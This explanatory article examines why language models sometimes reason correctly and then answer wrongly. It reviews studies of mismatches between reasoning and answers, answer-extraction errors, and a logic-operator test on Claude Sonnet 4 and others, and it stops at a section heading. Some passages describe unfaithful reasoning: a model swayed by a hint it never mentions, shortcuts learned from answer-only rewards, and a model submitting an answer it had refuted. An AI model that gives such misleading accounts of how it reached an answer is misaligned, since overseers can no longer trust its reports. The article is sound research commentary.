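# Whether a language model understands a question when its reasoning is right and its final answer is wrong

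## Reasoning text, final answers and the question of understanding

A language model is a computer system trained to predict the next piece of text. When given a hard question, it often writes out its working before answering. The working and the final answer usually agree, but not always. For example, a model might correctly work out that the answer to a multiple-choice arithmetic problem is 68, which is option B, and then write that the answer is C.

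If a student's working on an exam is right but the final answer is wrong, a teacher would probably assume that the student could do the problem and copied down the wrong letter. It is harder to know what to assume about a language model, because its written reasoning may have produced the answer or may have had very little to do with it, and the text looks the same either way.

### How a model writes its reasoning and its answer

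Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A decoding rule picks one, the software adds it to the end of the sequence, and the computation runs again on the longer sequence. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, explains, the original prompt and everything the model has generated so far influence each new token. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write one turn of this loop as

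Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ)

where Sₖ is the text so far, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". They compare it to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds the person's memory resets. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word, and nothing carries over except what is on the board. (Real systems do store some intermediate values to save time, but the model could recompute all of them from the text.) This is why written working helps. A single pass through the model can do only so much computation, and a result on the board is available to every later pass.

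The model generates the final answer in the same loop as the reasoning. No separate component reads the working, extracts the conclusion and reports it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, a language model trained to write long reasoning text before it answers. In the paper's template, the model writes its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, all in one continuous output. In the arithmetic example, the model produced the letter C as one more token, in the same way as the 68.

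The answer token depends on all the preceding text, including the working, the question, the list of options and any stray remark in the prompt. Through attention, the model scores the earlier positions for relevance at each position and blends in information from them in proportion to the scores. The line where the working ends doesn't necessarily get the highest scores. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes two paths to the answer, one from the prompt through the reasoning text and one directly from the prompt. A model can use both at once. Multiple choice also requires the model to find 68 among the options and give its letter, and it can get this wrong even when the working is flawless.

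A wrong final answer can also result from chance. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy case in which the text so far is "The dog chased" and the model assigns probabilities of 0.659 to "cat", 0.242 to "ball" and 0.099 to "car". A random draw from those probabilities yields "ball" about a quarter of the time. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the less probable tokens rarer, and halving it in the toy case raises the probability of "cat" to about 0.86. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, removes the randomness.

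Suppose that the arithmetic model, having written 68, assigns 0.90 to B and 0.06 to C. Under plain sampling it will answer C in about six runs out of a hundred. With these probabilities it would never answer C under greedy decoding, so a C under greedy decoding would mean that the model had ranked C above B. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, asks readers to distinguish the distribution a model has learned from any particular sample of it. Here, that means not treating a C drawn by chance as evidence that the model ranks C first.

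Training makes a model's final answer likely to agree with its reasoning, but doesn't require it to. In most of the text that models learn from, worked solutions end in the answer they work out, so a model that predicts such text well will tend to do the same. But Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that developers should train for consistency directly, observe that the standard objectives score each output on its own, regardless of whether it fits with related outputs. The score may also ignore whether the parts of a single output fit together. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version of its model that used only reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that score well), with a reward that depended only on a correct final answer in the right format. A wrong answer after perfect working therefore earned no accuracy reward, just as it would have after nonsense, while a right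 answer earned the full accuracy reward even if the working was botched. Such training does discourage a model from writing 68 and then choosing C, but only because C is wrong, not because it disagrees with the working.

### The four combinations

The reasoning can be right or wrong and so can the answer, which gives four combinations. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, set them out as a grid, and Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, sort the outputs of reasoning models in the same way. For the arithmetic problem, supposing that option C is 71, they look like this:

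| Reasoning text | Final answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Works out 68, answers B |
| Right | Wrong | Works out 68, answers C |
| Wrong | Right | Works out 71, answers B |
| Wrong | Wrong | Works out 71, answers C |

A model's reasoning text can be right when its final answer is wrong. *TRACE* (2026), a method for grading the quality of a model's arguments, lists this among its failure types as "wrong final selection", and the logic experiment in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) isolates it.

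The broader term "mismatch" covers any case in which the reasoning text supports one answer and the final answer is another, whichever of them is correct. A model that works out 71 and then gives the correct answer, B, has produced a mismatch. Some cases in the bottom row of the table are also mismatches, such as when a model works out 71 and then answers D, which is wrong and doesn't match its reasoning. A count of mismatches will therefore usually be higher than a count of right reasoning with wrong answers.

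The standard for right reasoning also matters, because a wrong final answer is more surprising when the standard is stricter. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways…*, accept only outputs in which every step is correct. Phan and colleagues compare the conclusion of the reasoning with the known answer. A model that reached 68 through two errors that cancelled out would pass the check on conclusions but fail the check on steps. A high score from *TRACE* means something different, because a well-built argument from a false premise can earn one, and the false premise would then explain the wrong answer.

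### Faithful reasoning

Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its final answer, and unfaithful if it misreports this. Text can be unfaithful without a mismatch between the working and the answer, though the two problems are easy to confuse. In a variant of the earlier example, the prompt includes a remark that a certain professor favours C. The model writes fluent working that ends in 71, answers C and never mentions the professor. If the model chose C because of the remark, the text is unfaithful even though the working and the answer agree.

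Anyone who can follow the reasoning can spot a mismatch between it and the final answer. Unfaithfulness is much harder to see because reasoning text tends to sound sensible whatever produced the answer. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from the Canadian AI institute Amii, likens the text to a tutor helping someone study. Finding out what produced the answer generally takes an experiment.

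Researchers have not settled on one definition of faithfulness. Barez, Wu and colleagues use a strict one in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*: the steps must be sound, the answer must depend on them, and the text must disclose every relevant cause. They call text causal if changing the steps would change the answer. Under their definition, causal text can still be unfaithful because it may omit other influences on the answer.

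Jia and colleagues express similar requirements in terms of information theory. Write P for the prompt, R for the reasoning text and A for the answer. The text is sufficient if H(A | R) is low, meaning that the text leaves little uncertainty about the answer. It is complete if I(P; A | R) is close to zero, meaning that the prompt adds almost no information about the answer once the text is known. It is necessary if altering R alters A. Testing necessity requires an intervention, because reading transcripts can't establish it. Wang and colleagues describe the two extremes that an intervention could reveal. If someone changes the 68 in the working to 71 before the model answers, a purely "stepwise" model uses the edited number and answers C, while a purely "skip-step" model works from the question instead and still answers B.

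On some definitions, a mismatch between reasoning and answer is automatically unfaithful. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) requires the two to take the same position, unless the later text identifies and justifies the change, and also requires the reasoning to have some causal influence. By that standard, 68 followed by an unexplained C fails. This is a reasonable rule for auditing a model's outputs, but it decides too much in advance for explaining them, because the 68 could be an accurate record of the computation up to the last step, where something went wrong. The sufficiency condition shows the difference, since working that ends in 68 would leave an outside reader almost certain that the answer was B, even though the model gave C.

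### Three questions about understanding

"Does it understand the question?" runs together at least three things that one might want to know.

One question is whether the model can use the information reliably. Lin recommends asking which concrete tasks a system can reliably perform, and by that standard a single wrong letter means little. Linguists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, what someone produces on a given occasion, and fluent speakers often misspeak. A model that picks the right option in 99 runs out of 100 can use its result. If it writes 68 and then C on every run, the error is more than a slip, because the model does the arithmetic correctly but cannot turn the result into the right answer, at least in this format.

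Researchers can also ask whether the model has internal states that represent the answer. As a model processes text, it computes numbers called activations. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read specific information from them, and a probe might find B in the activations while the model writes C. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) argues that representations partly drive what models do, and that this bears on whether models have knowledge and understanding. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) go further and link kinds of understanding to kinds of internal organisation. On their account, a model with the most basic kind connects the different appearances of one thing. A richer kind involves keeping track of facts about the world, and the most demanding kind involves a compact circuit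 that connects facts, in place of a store of memorised ones.

A model can represent something internally without using it reliably. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts accounts of understanding based on abilities with accounts based on internal models of the world, and a machine may satisfy one kind but not the other. An example would be a model that represents the answer as B internally but writes C.

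Understanding can also mean comprehension, as when a person grasps a meaning. A pocket calculator always adds correctly and can store 68 in a register, but hardly anyone thinks it grasps what 68 is. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that a language model's structured internal representations do not settle whether it has knowledge or understanding in the human sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as deeply divided on the matter. One old worry is Stevan Harnad's symbol-grounding problem, which is closely related to John Searle's Chinese room. A system whose symbols are defined only by other symbols is like someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary.

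A mismatch between the reasoning and the final answer is direct evidence about the model's reliability, though a single case is weak evidence. It also gives researchers a reason to look for the answer inside the model. But it is almost no evidence about whether the model understood the problem, because answering B instead of C would not have established understanding either.

### What could put a C after a 68

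There are at least six possible explanations for the wrong final answer. The model may have made an error in stating the answer, because random sampling picked an unlikely token or because the model matched 68 to the wrong letter. A habit from training may have overridden the reasoning, such as a tendency to favour one letter or to give the stock answer to a familiar-looking problem. The 68 may have been a guess, since a model that tries several values will sometimes include the right one without having better grounds for it than for the others. Outside pressure, such as a user insisting on C, may have changed the answer. The reasoning text may not have affected the answer, so that the model would have written C after any working or none. Or the grading may be wrong, if the output gave B in a form that the grading program missed.

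These explanations lead to different predictions. If the error came from an unlucky draw, it should mostly disappear when the model answers again. If it came from a habit, the same kind of error should recur, and if the habit concerns the letter, the error should stay with that letter after the options are shuffled. If it came from pressure, deleting the remark that applied the pressure should remove the effect. If the reasoning text never governed the answer, editing that text should not change the answer. The explanations can overlap, since when pressure acts directly from the prompt, the reasoning text does not govern the answer either.

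Catching grading errors requires reading the outputs and checking what each category includes. Song and colleagues check final selections by string matching, and their category of correct reasoning with a wrong selection includes outputs in which the model never selects an option. In those cases the model has failed to finish, which is different from choosing a wrong option.

The candidate explanations also differ in how much they count against the model. A slip leaves the model's ability to solve the problem intact. If the 68 was only a guess, the model never had that ability, and calling its reasoning right was too generous.

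## How often reasoning and answer disagree on standard tests

On ordinary multiple-choice questions in English, mismatches between reasoning and answer are uncommon. *Beg to Differ* (Ovalle, Ross and colleagues, 2025) found them in 0.9% to 3.1% of outputs, depending on the model. Cases with right reasoning and a wrong answer, like the 68 followed by a C, can only be some of those. The estimates depend on an automated judge that makes mistakes.

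### Removing the answer and inferring it from the reasoning

Ovalle and colleagues tested six models from the Llama and Qwen families on Global MMLU, a multilingual version of a widely used exam-style test. They chose mostly factual subjects, such as history and government, and ran the questions in English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Ukrainian and Korean. Each model had to reason step by step and put its choice between answer tags. They used another model to translate the non-English outputs into English, then cut off the final answer. They gave the remaining text, along with the question and options, to a language model acting as judge, which named the option that the text supported.

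The trace inconsistency rate is the share of outputs in which the reasoning text (the "trace") does not support the model's answer. In the arithmetic example, the judge would read the working, pick B and record a mismatch, because the model had answered C. The procedure doesn't need an answer key, so it can find a mismatch whether the reasoning or the answer is right.

The judge reviewed 66,615 outputs. The table gives some of the resulting mismatch rates. The last column is each model's English error rate multiplied by the mismatch rate among its wrong answers.

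| Model | English, all answers | Korean, all answers | English, wrong answers only | Wrong and mismatched, as a share of all English answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.6% | 12.6% | 10.9% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.8% | 11.7% | 10.6% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.0% | 13.3% | 12.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 3.1% | 9.6% | 11.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.2% | 9.8% | 8.9% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | 0.9% | 8.5% | 3.4% | 0.4% |

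Llama 4 Scout's results show how the last column is calculated. The model answered 87.06% of the English questions correctly and 12.94% incorrectly. Of the wrong answers, 10.85% did not match the reasoning text, which is 1.4% of all its English answers (0.1294 × 0.1085 ≈ 0.014). Of the right answers, 1.38% also did not match the reasoning text, which adds another 1.2% of the total. So nearly half of this model's mismatches came with a right answer.

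If the judge read the outputs correctly, at most 1.4% of Llama 4 Scout's English answers were wrong after reasoning that pointed to the right option. The share could be as low as zero, because the reasoning in the outputs counted in the 1.4% may have supported a different wrong option, and Ovalle and colleagues do not report the split. Even where the reasoning reached the right option, its steps may contain errors, because the judge did not verify each one.

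Mismatches were much more common among wrong answers than among right ones. Ovalle and colleagues suggest that mismatches may reflect the models' uncertainty. Some of the gap would arise anyway, because a model that reasons correctly but then states a different answer gets the question wrong. The judge could also have widened the gap. If its own knowledge biased it towards correct options, it would disagree with the model mostly when the model was wrong. Its instructions prohibited using outside knowledge, but it may not have followed them.

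### How good the judge was

The evidence that the judge could read reasoning text correctly is weak. Two human annotators read a sample of outputs and agreed about the supported answer 80% of the time. The judge matched their answer on 15 of the 24 outputs on which they agreed, or 62.5%. With so few outputs, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 79%. A judge with an agreement rate in that range is poorly suited to measuring something that happens 3% of the time.

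A judge that misread more than a third of all outputs at random would have reported far more mismatches than this one did, because most random misreadings would pick an option other than the model's answer. The 24 outputs may have been unusually hard. Or the judge may have tended to pick the model's answer where people chose another option or none, in which case the true mismatch rate is higher than the published one. This second possibility is a real worry because the judge, Llama 4 Scout, was one of the six models under test, and a model may fill the gaps in an argument in the same way as the model that wrote it.

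The judge could also err in the other direction. One question in the paper's appendix asks where population growth has been greatest. In its reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B goes through the four options and selects D, which describes Africa as poor but growing steadily. The judge marked both A and D as supported and returned A. If the model's final answer was D, as its reasoning suggests, the judge recorded a mismatch where there was none.

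The rate may also leave out any texts that the judge called inconclusive. The definition counts such texts as failing to support the answer, but the researchers kept only cases with a valid letter from A to D, and the paper leaves it unclear whether this meant the model's letter or the judge's.

The high Korean rates probably come from a fault in the data rather than from bad reasoning. The appendix breaks down the mismatches among right answers by subject, and the rate for world history in Korean is between 44% and 51% for all six models. Llama 4 Scout's rate is between 1.0% and 1.4% for world history in the other five languages, and below 4% for most other subjects in Korean. It would be strange for six models to reason so badly about world history only in Korean and still get the answers right. The model and the judge may, for example, have been given the options in different orders.

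This matters for the paper's main conclusion that mismatches are at least twice as common in languages with non-Latin scripts. Without Korean, Llama 4 Scout's average for those languages falls from about 7.3% to 5.6%, still above the 3.3% for English and Spanish. Translation errors could explain part of the remaining gap, since a native speaker who checked 30 outputs translated from Spanish found errors in two.

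### Right answers after reasoning that points elsewhere

In models that answer questions about images, a right final answer after wrong reasoning seems to be more common than a wrong answer after right reasoning. In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained four small Qwen models by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers in the right format. GPT-5 then compared the conclusion of the reasoning in each output with the final answer. When the two disagreed, the final answer was right more often than the conclusion of the reasoning.

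In one example, the question is whether a traffic cone or a trailer is closer to the camera. The model reasons that the trailer looks larger and must therefore be closer. It then answers "traffic cone", which is correct.

On PuzzleVQA, which asks the model to find the missing piece of a visual pattern, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a right answer with mismatched reasoning in 12.9% of its responses and a wrong answer with mismatched reasoning in 3.6%. Reasoning that reaches a different conclusion from a right answer must be wrong, so at most 3.6% of responses combined right reasoning with a wrong answer. The paper's figures conflict on MathVision, a set of maths problems with pictures. It reports a mismatch rate of 15.8% for the same model in one place, but its figures elsewhere imply about 61%, nearly all of it with wrong answers. Outputs without a clear conclusion may account for the difference, since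 the labelling rules count them as inconsistent but the definition of the rate seems to leave them out.

Cao and colleagues attribute the mismatches to training. As with DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a model can learn a shortcut from the picture to the answer. When they added a reward for agreement between reasoning and answer, mismatches on PuzzleVQA fell from 16.3% to 3.4%, while accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 76.6%. This shows that training can remove most of the mismatches, but not that training on answers alone caused them.

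Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on that point in *AutoRubric*, because they measured the same model before and after training. Across five benchmarks of questions about images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B initially gave right answers with mismatched reasoning on 3.8% of questions. The figure was 6.7% after training that rewarded only the answer, and 2.0% after training that also rewarded the model for including key steps of a sound solution. They also tested their judge more thoroughly. In a manual check of 100 outputs, it caught more than 85% of the mismatches, and more than 90% of those it flagged were real. Rewarding only the answer therefore seems to make the problem worse, though the model already had it before this training.

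When a model gives a right answer after wrong reasoning, the answer must come at least partly from something other than the written conclusion, or from luck. This makes correct reasoning before a wrong answer weaker evidence that a model understood the question. If one model can answer "traffic cone" in spite of its reasoning, another model's correct reasoning may have had just as little effect on its wrong answer. Right answers after wrong reasoning may be more common on questions with pictures, since a model can describe an image badly and still use it well. In the English text-only results for Llama 4 Scout, mismatches between reasoning and answer were split almost evenly between right and wrong answers.

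Some of the mismatches these studies count involve reasoning too incomplete to contradict the answer, so they are not examples of right reasoning followed by a wrong answer. The smallest of the four models that Cao and colleagues trained, Qwen2-VL-2B, had a mismatch rate of 100% on PuzzleVQA even though it got 51% of the answers right. Their definition includes reasoning that never reaches a conclusion, and they note that small models may write incomplete or vacuous reasoning. Larger and newer models also write such reasoning. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), which examined outputs from AI safety tests, found its highest count of inconsistencies in Gemini 3.1 Pro on a multiple-choice test. In most of these, the reasoning was too thin to have plausibly produced the answer. No model in that study had uniformly high or low rates across the tests, so a model's rate on one test is a poor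 guide to its rate on another.

### When the software misreads the answer

A grading program can also create a mismatch between reasoning and answer that isn't in the model's output. Such programs typically search the output for a phrase like "the answer is B". Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, compared five extraction methods on five reasoning models. On one output from Qwen3-32B, one method found no answer and another took its answer from the middle of the reasoning. A method that looks for the last standalone capital letter returned C, which was the symbol for a unit of measurement in the text of an option, so comparing the reasoning with that extracted answer would have shown a false mismatch.

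Programs that extract answers are especially likely to misread responses to questions that ask which statement is *not* correct. A model answering such a question will identify several correct statements along the way, and a program searching for the phrase "is correct" may record one of them as the final answer. The record would then look the same as one in which the model reasoned soundly but chose the wrong option.

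The method used to extract a model's final answer can greatly change its score. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen3-32B scored 3.3% with the strictest search and 95.0% with the best method. A score of 3.3% is clearly suspect, but smaller errors are easier to miss. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that answer extraction failed on 2.6% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's outputs on MMLU, and on 25.2% of its outputs on GPQA, a harder science test. For one model with 1.7 billion parameters, it failed on 94% of MMLU outputs. Extraction can also fail when an output reaches a token limit before giving an answer.

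*ABCD* (2026) found that, for most of the models it tested on the harder test MMLU-Pro, about 98% of outputs followed the requested format and the main search rules could find an answer in them. But the remaining 2% is about as large as the English mismatch rates that Ovalle and colleagues measured. When an output contains no answer, the *ABCD* software picks one at random, and with up to ten options, a random pick will usually disagree with the answer the reasoning supports. Ovalle and colleagues avoided much of this problem by asking for answer tags and keeping only valid letters.

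Number formats in other languages can also cause grading errors. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examines a program for grading multilingual maths answers that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it. German uses the full stop to separate thousands, so the program would turn a correct answer of 1.000, meaning one thousand, into 1.

Jo and colleagues propose giving the model its own output again, followed by the word "Answer:", and grading what it writes next. They hand-labelled 300 outputs on which this method and the search rules disagreed, and the new method matched the human labels far more often. The method is sensible for grading a test, but it could hide mismatches between reasoning and answer. A model that wrote 68 and then C might well write B, the option that matches 68, when asked again. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that the regenerated answer can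 differ from the one the model stated, so a researcher who wants to know whether a model contradicted itself has to look at the original output.

### What counting can and cannot show

When one judge reads two models' outputs on the same questions, many of its errors will affect both models' disagreement rates, so a large difference between the rates is more trustworthy than either rate alone. Qwen3-32B's disagreement rate in English was less than half as high in thinking mode, in which it writes long reasoning before answering. This is probably a real improvement, but it may not apply to newer models, since all six in the study date from 2024 or 2025.

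Even a perfect count of mismatches would not show why they happened. Ovalle and colleagues used each model's recommended sampling settings, or a standard random sampling method if there were none, so some mismatches may be due to chance. The count also misses unfaithful reasoning that agrees with the answer.

To count the cases where right reasoning is followed by a wrong answer, someone also has to establish that the reasoning was right. For most history questions this takes judgment, because the written reasoning mixes recalled facts with loose argument. It is much easier when a program can check every written step.

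## Logic problems in which every written step can be checked

Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri (2026) used true-or-false logic problems, in which every written step can be checked, in *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*. They found 31 outputs in which Claude Sonnet 4, released by Anthropic in 2025, got every step right and still gave the wrong answer. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can reason correctly and answer wrongly. But it comes mostly from one model, and the cause is less certain than the paper suggests.

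### The Novel Operator Test

In logic, an operator takes two inputs, each true or false, and returns true or false. AND, for example, returns true only when both inputs are true. Rao and colleagues' Novel Operator Test uses nine operators. Four are standard: AND, OR, XOR (true when exactly one input is true) and IF-THEN (false only when the first input is true and the second is false). Four more have the invented names BLIF, TARN, QUEX and DREM. The ninth, ZENT, is XOR under an invented name, so comparing the two shows the effect of the name alone.

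The prompt defines each operator with a truth table, which lists the result for every pair of inputs. TARN is true only when both inputs are false:

| First input | Second input | Result of TARN |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | False |
| True | False | False |
| False | True | False |
| False | False | True |

Each problem chains several operations, and its depth is the number of operations. A depth-2 problem might ask for the value of (True TARN False) TARN False. The two inputs in brackets are not both false, so the first step gives False. The second step is False TARN False, which gives True. The error at issue occurs when a model writes both steps correctly but gives False as its final answer.

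The problems use new names for old logical operators. Only sixteen truth tables are possible with two inputs, and logicians named them long ago (TARN is usually called NOR). But models have presumably never seen NOR called TARN, so they must either work from the table or recognise the operator in it.

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's QwQ-32B. In the deeper half of the test, depths 6 to 10, they used 50 problems per operator at each depth, or 450 per depth. To save money, they ran QwQ-32B only at depths 7 and 10 in this half.

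### Right steps and wrong answers at depth 7

Claude made far more errors at depth 7 than at the depths on either side. The error counts below follow from the accuracy figures that Rao and colleagues report.

| Depth | AND, OR, XOR, IF-THEN (200 problems) | BLIF, TARN, QUEX, DREM (200 problems) | ZENT (50 problems) | All errors (450 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 11 | 2 | 14 |
| 7 | 8 | 13 | 10 | 31 |
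| 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Claude got 31 of the problems at depth 7 wrong, or about 7%. In each, all seven written steps were correct and the true answer was True, but Claude gave False as its final answer. Ten of the errors were on ZENT, eight on IF-THEN, eight on DREM and five on TARN. GPT-4o and o3-mini made no errors at this depth, and both scored at least 98% on all three groups of operators at every depth from 6 to 10.

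All 31 errors were on problems whose answer was True, so something was biasing Claude towards answering False. Random errors would have fallen on both kinds of problem. If half the problems had the answer True and each problem was equally likely to go wrong, the chance of all 31 errors falling on the True ones would be about one in two billion.

Claude made no errors on OR, where almost every long chain comes out True, so a general reluctance to say True doesn't explain its errors elsewhere. It also made none on XOR or BLIF, which the researchers treat as controls. XOR is a good control, but BLIF probably isn't. BLIF returns true only when its first input is true and its second is false, so a chain of seven BLIFs comes out True only if the first of the eight inputs is true and all the others are false. With random inputs, that happens on average once in 256 problems. Unless the researchers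 balanced the answers, probably none of Claude's 50 BLIF problems had True as the correct answer.

Rao and colleagues also built mixed chains to check that the effect didn't depend on repeating one operator. Some cycled through the four invented operators, and others alternated invented operators with standard ones. Claude made 19 errors on these chains, and 17 of them had correct steps and a wrong answer. GPT-4o scored between 82% and 100%, which was worse than on the single-operator chains, and made most of its errors at depth 7.

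The researchers suggest that the chain first becomes too long for Claude to extract the answer reliably at depth 7, and that the model may switch to a more cautious approach from depth 8. The results fit this poorly. Claude had already made 14 errors at depth 6, where it made nearly as many on the invented operators as it did at depth 7, and the working is only about 350 tokens long. The researchers also attribute the errors to a structural property of generating text one token at a time. GPT-4o generates text in the same way and made none of these errors on the same 450 problems, so this property alone can't explain them.

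### Changing the temperature and the prompt

Rao and colleagues describe the pattern as stable at temperatures from 0 to 1, but only 46% of the original errors recurred at temperature zero (greedy decoding). Both findings can hold if the number of errors stays roughly the same while the problems that fail change from run to run. So for more than half of the failing problems, False was not a fixed response. Those errors look like slips, though they lean strongly toward False.

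Another experiment made the model look up each step explicitly. The prompt set out numbered steps with blanks for the results, gave each intermediate result a label, and ended with a line for the final answer. On a new set of 300 problems, Claude made 34 errors under the standard prompt and none under the lookup prompt. The 34 errors show that the original 31 didn't depend on one unlucky sample of problems. The improvement ranged from 8 to 30 percentage points depending on the operator, and the smallest gain, on DREM, could have been due to chance.

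Claude's steps were already right in the outputs that failed, so the lookups in the new prompt can't have helped by correcting its reasoning. Something else about the prompt must have helped, such as the labels on the intermediate results or the fixed place for the answer.

### Where the answer comes in the output

The standard prompt included the instruction "Answer with only True or False", but Claude's failing outputs averaged about 348 tokens, so it didn't follow the instruction strictly. The instruction might have led it to answer first and explain afterwards. If Claude wrote False and then worked its way to True, the errors were hasty guesses that the later working contradicted, which would be much less surprising than reaching True and then misreporting it.

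Rao and colleagues favour the explanation that the model failed to extract the answer from a long chain. This explanation holds only if the model wrote its working before its answer, and the position of the word "False" in the 31 outputs would show whether it did. The success of the lookup prompt doesn't show this, because that prompt both forced the lookups and put the answer last, so it would have removed the errors in either case.

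A cleaner test would ask Claude to show its working in its own way and end with a labeled final answer. The researchers ran this control on GPT-4o at depths 2 and 5, but not on Claude at depth 7, where it would have been most useful.

Models sometimes keep an early answer after refuting it. *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* (Rathva, 2026) describes a model that proves its own answer wrong while checking it, acknowledges the contradiction and submits the answer anyway.

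The grading program could also have caused errors by taking an intermediate "True" or "False" from the working as the final answer. If it recorded False whenever it failed to find an answer, that would also produce errors in one direction only. Such a fault would not obviously explain why Claude did so much better at depth 8, but only the raw outputs can rule it out.

### Answering without working at depth 2

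GPT-4o had trouble with much shorter problems, for a different reason. It got every problem right at depth 1 and at least 92% right on every operator at depth 3, but at depth 2 it scored 62% on XOR, 54% on DREM and 36% on TARN. Its answers averaged one token on the XOR problems and five on the TARN problems, so it was mostly answering without any written reasoning that a wrong answer could contradict.

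A score of 36% is worse than guessing. On random inputs, three in eight TARN chains of this length are True, so a model that always answered True would score about 37%. GPT-4o may have been answering True almost always. When Rao and colleagues asked it to show its work on a smaller set of problems, its TARN score rose from 33% to 100%, and its average output grew from 8 tokens to 502.

The researchers infer that models have internalised familiar operators and can apply them in a single token, while unfamiliar ones need written reasoning. GPT-4o's results only partly support this. When it answered in one token, it got every AND and OR problem right, but only 62% of XOR problems and 62% of IF-THEN problems, though those operators are just as familiar. On BLIF, which is unfamiliar, its one-token answers were right 96% of the time. The easy problems may be those where one answer is much more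 common. For example, a depth-2 chain of ANDs or BLIFs is False seven times in eight.

A bias towards one answer also makes it harder to show that models substitute a familiar operator for a new one. All 14 of Claude's errors on DREM at depth 2 matched the answer that a chain of ANDs would give. But such chains are nearly always False, so a bias towards False would produce most of the same matches.

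The format in which the prompt defined the operators also affected the scores. At depth 2, GPT-4o scored 72.5% on the invented operators when the prompt defined them with truth tables and 93.5% when it defined them in program code. At depth 1, it scored higher with tables (100%) than with code (72%). A model that understood the definitions well shouldn't be so sensitive to their format, at least when it answers without writing out its steps.

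Llama 3.1 70B made errors of this kind on long chains. Its score on QUEX fell to 40% at depth 9, where its wrong answers averaged 2 tokens and its right answers averaged 340. A count of wrong answers alone would not distinguish these errors, which Llama made without working the problems out, from those Claude made after working them out.

### Whether the operator's name matters

Rao and colleagues conclude that an unfamiliar name does not by itself interfere with reasoning, because their comparison found no significant effect (p ≥ 0.49). Their best support comes from Llama, which at depths 8 and 9 scored about 66% on the four invented operators but 96% and 92% on ZENT, so the invented names can't have been its main difficulty.

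Claude's results at depth 7 point the other way. It got all 50 XOR problems right but only 40 of the 50 ZENT problems, although the two operators differ only in name. If names made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would turn up about once in 800 comparisons. This was one of dozens of comparisons across models and depths, which weakens the evidence, but the gap is still hard to reconcile with the claim that names don't matter.

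GPT-4o showed the opposite gap at depth 2, scoring 62% on XOR and 82% on ZENT. Its outputs averaged one token for XOR and 52 for ZENT, so the likely reason is that the strange name prompted the model to write some working, which helped. Names may therefore affect accuracy indirectly, by changing how much a model writes before or after it commits to an answer, which could help in one setting and hurt in another.

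### Errors that come from running out of tokens

In an early version of the experiment, a 256-token output limit made names appear to have a large effect. GPT-4o scored 98% on XOR at depth 5 and 44% on ZENT, because it wrote longer answers for the unfamiliar name and the limit cut them off. When Rao and colleagues raised the limit to 2,048 tokens, the ZENT score rose to 100%.

Claude's 31 errors at depth 7 are probably not of this kind, since 348 tokens is far below the higher limit. This is less certain for QwQ-32B's 35 errors at the same depth. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model, so a limit of 2,048 tokens could have cut some of its answers short.

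The same issue came up in a public dispute in 2025, after researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models' performance collapsed on large puzzles. A critic whose comments appear in *give me a reason ing model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that many of the puzzles needed far more than 50,000 tokens of reasoning, which the models could not produce. Rathva treats truncation as a separate type of failure because a model may have found the right strategy but not reached an answer.

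### Newer models

All five models in the Novel Operator Test date from 2024 or 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on models from 2026. The closest recent evidence suggests that long chains of simple logic are no longer difficult for models. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested sixteen open-weight models, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5. Each model was given a starting fact and a chain of "if X then Y" rules, with random strings in place of X and Y, and had to determine whether the last item in the chain was true. Most models remained close to perfect on chains of up to 128 steps.

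This study handled answers carefully. The prompt asked for the final answer on a new line, the grading program discarded the thinking section and took the last answer word from the rest, and the researchers excluded truncated outputs from the accuracy figures. But every correct answer in this part of the test was True, so although a lean towards False like Claude's would have shown up clearly, a model that always answered True would have scored 100%. The steps were also easier, because the model only had to carry one fact forward and never had to look up a pair of inputs in a table. The results make it less likely that the length of a chain is enough to cause a wrong answer, but they don't show whether a 2026 model would still make mistakes on ZENT.

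### Reading the same working in a new conversation

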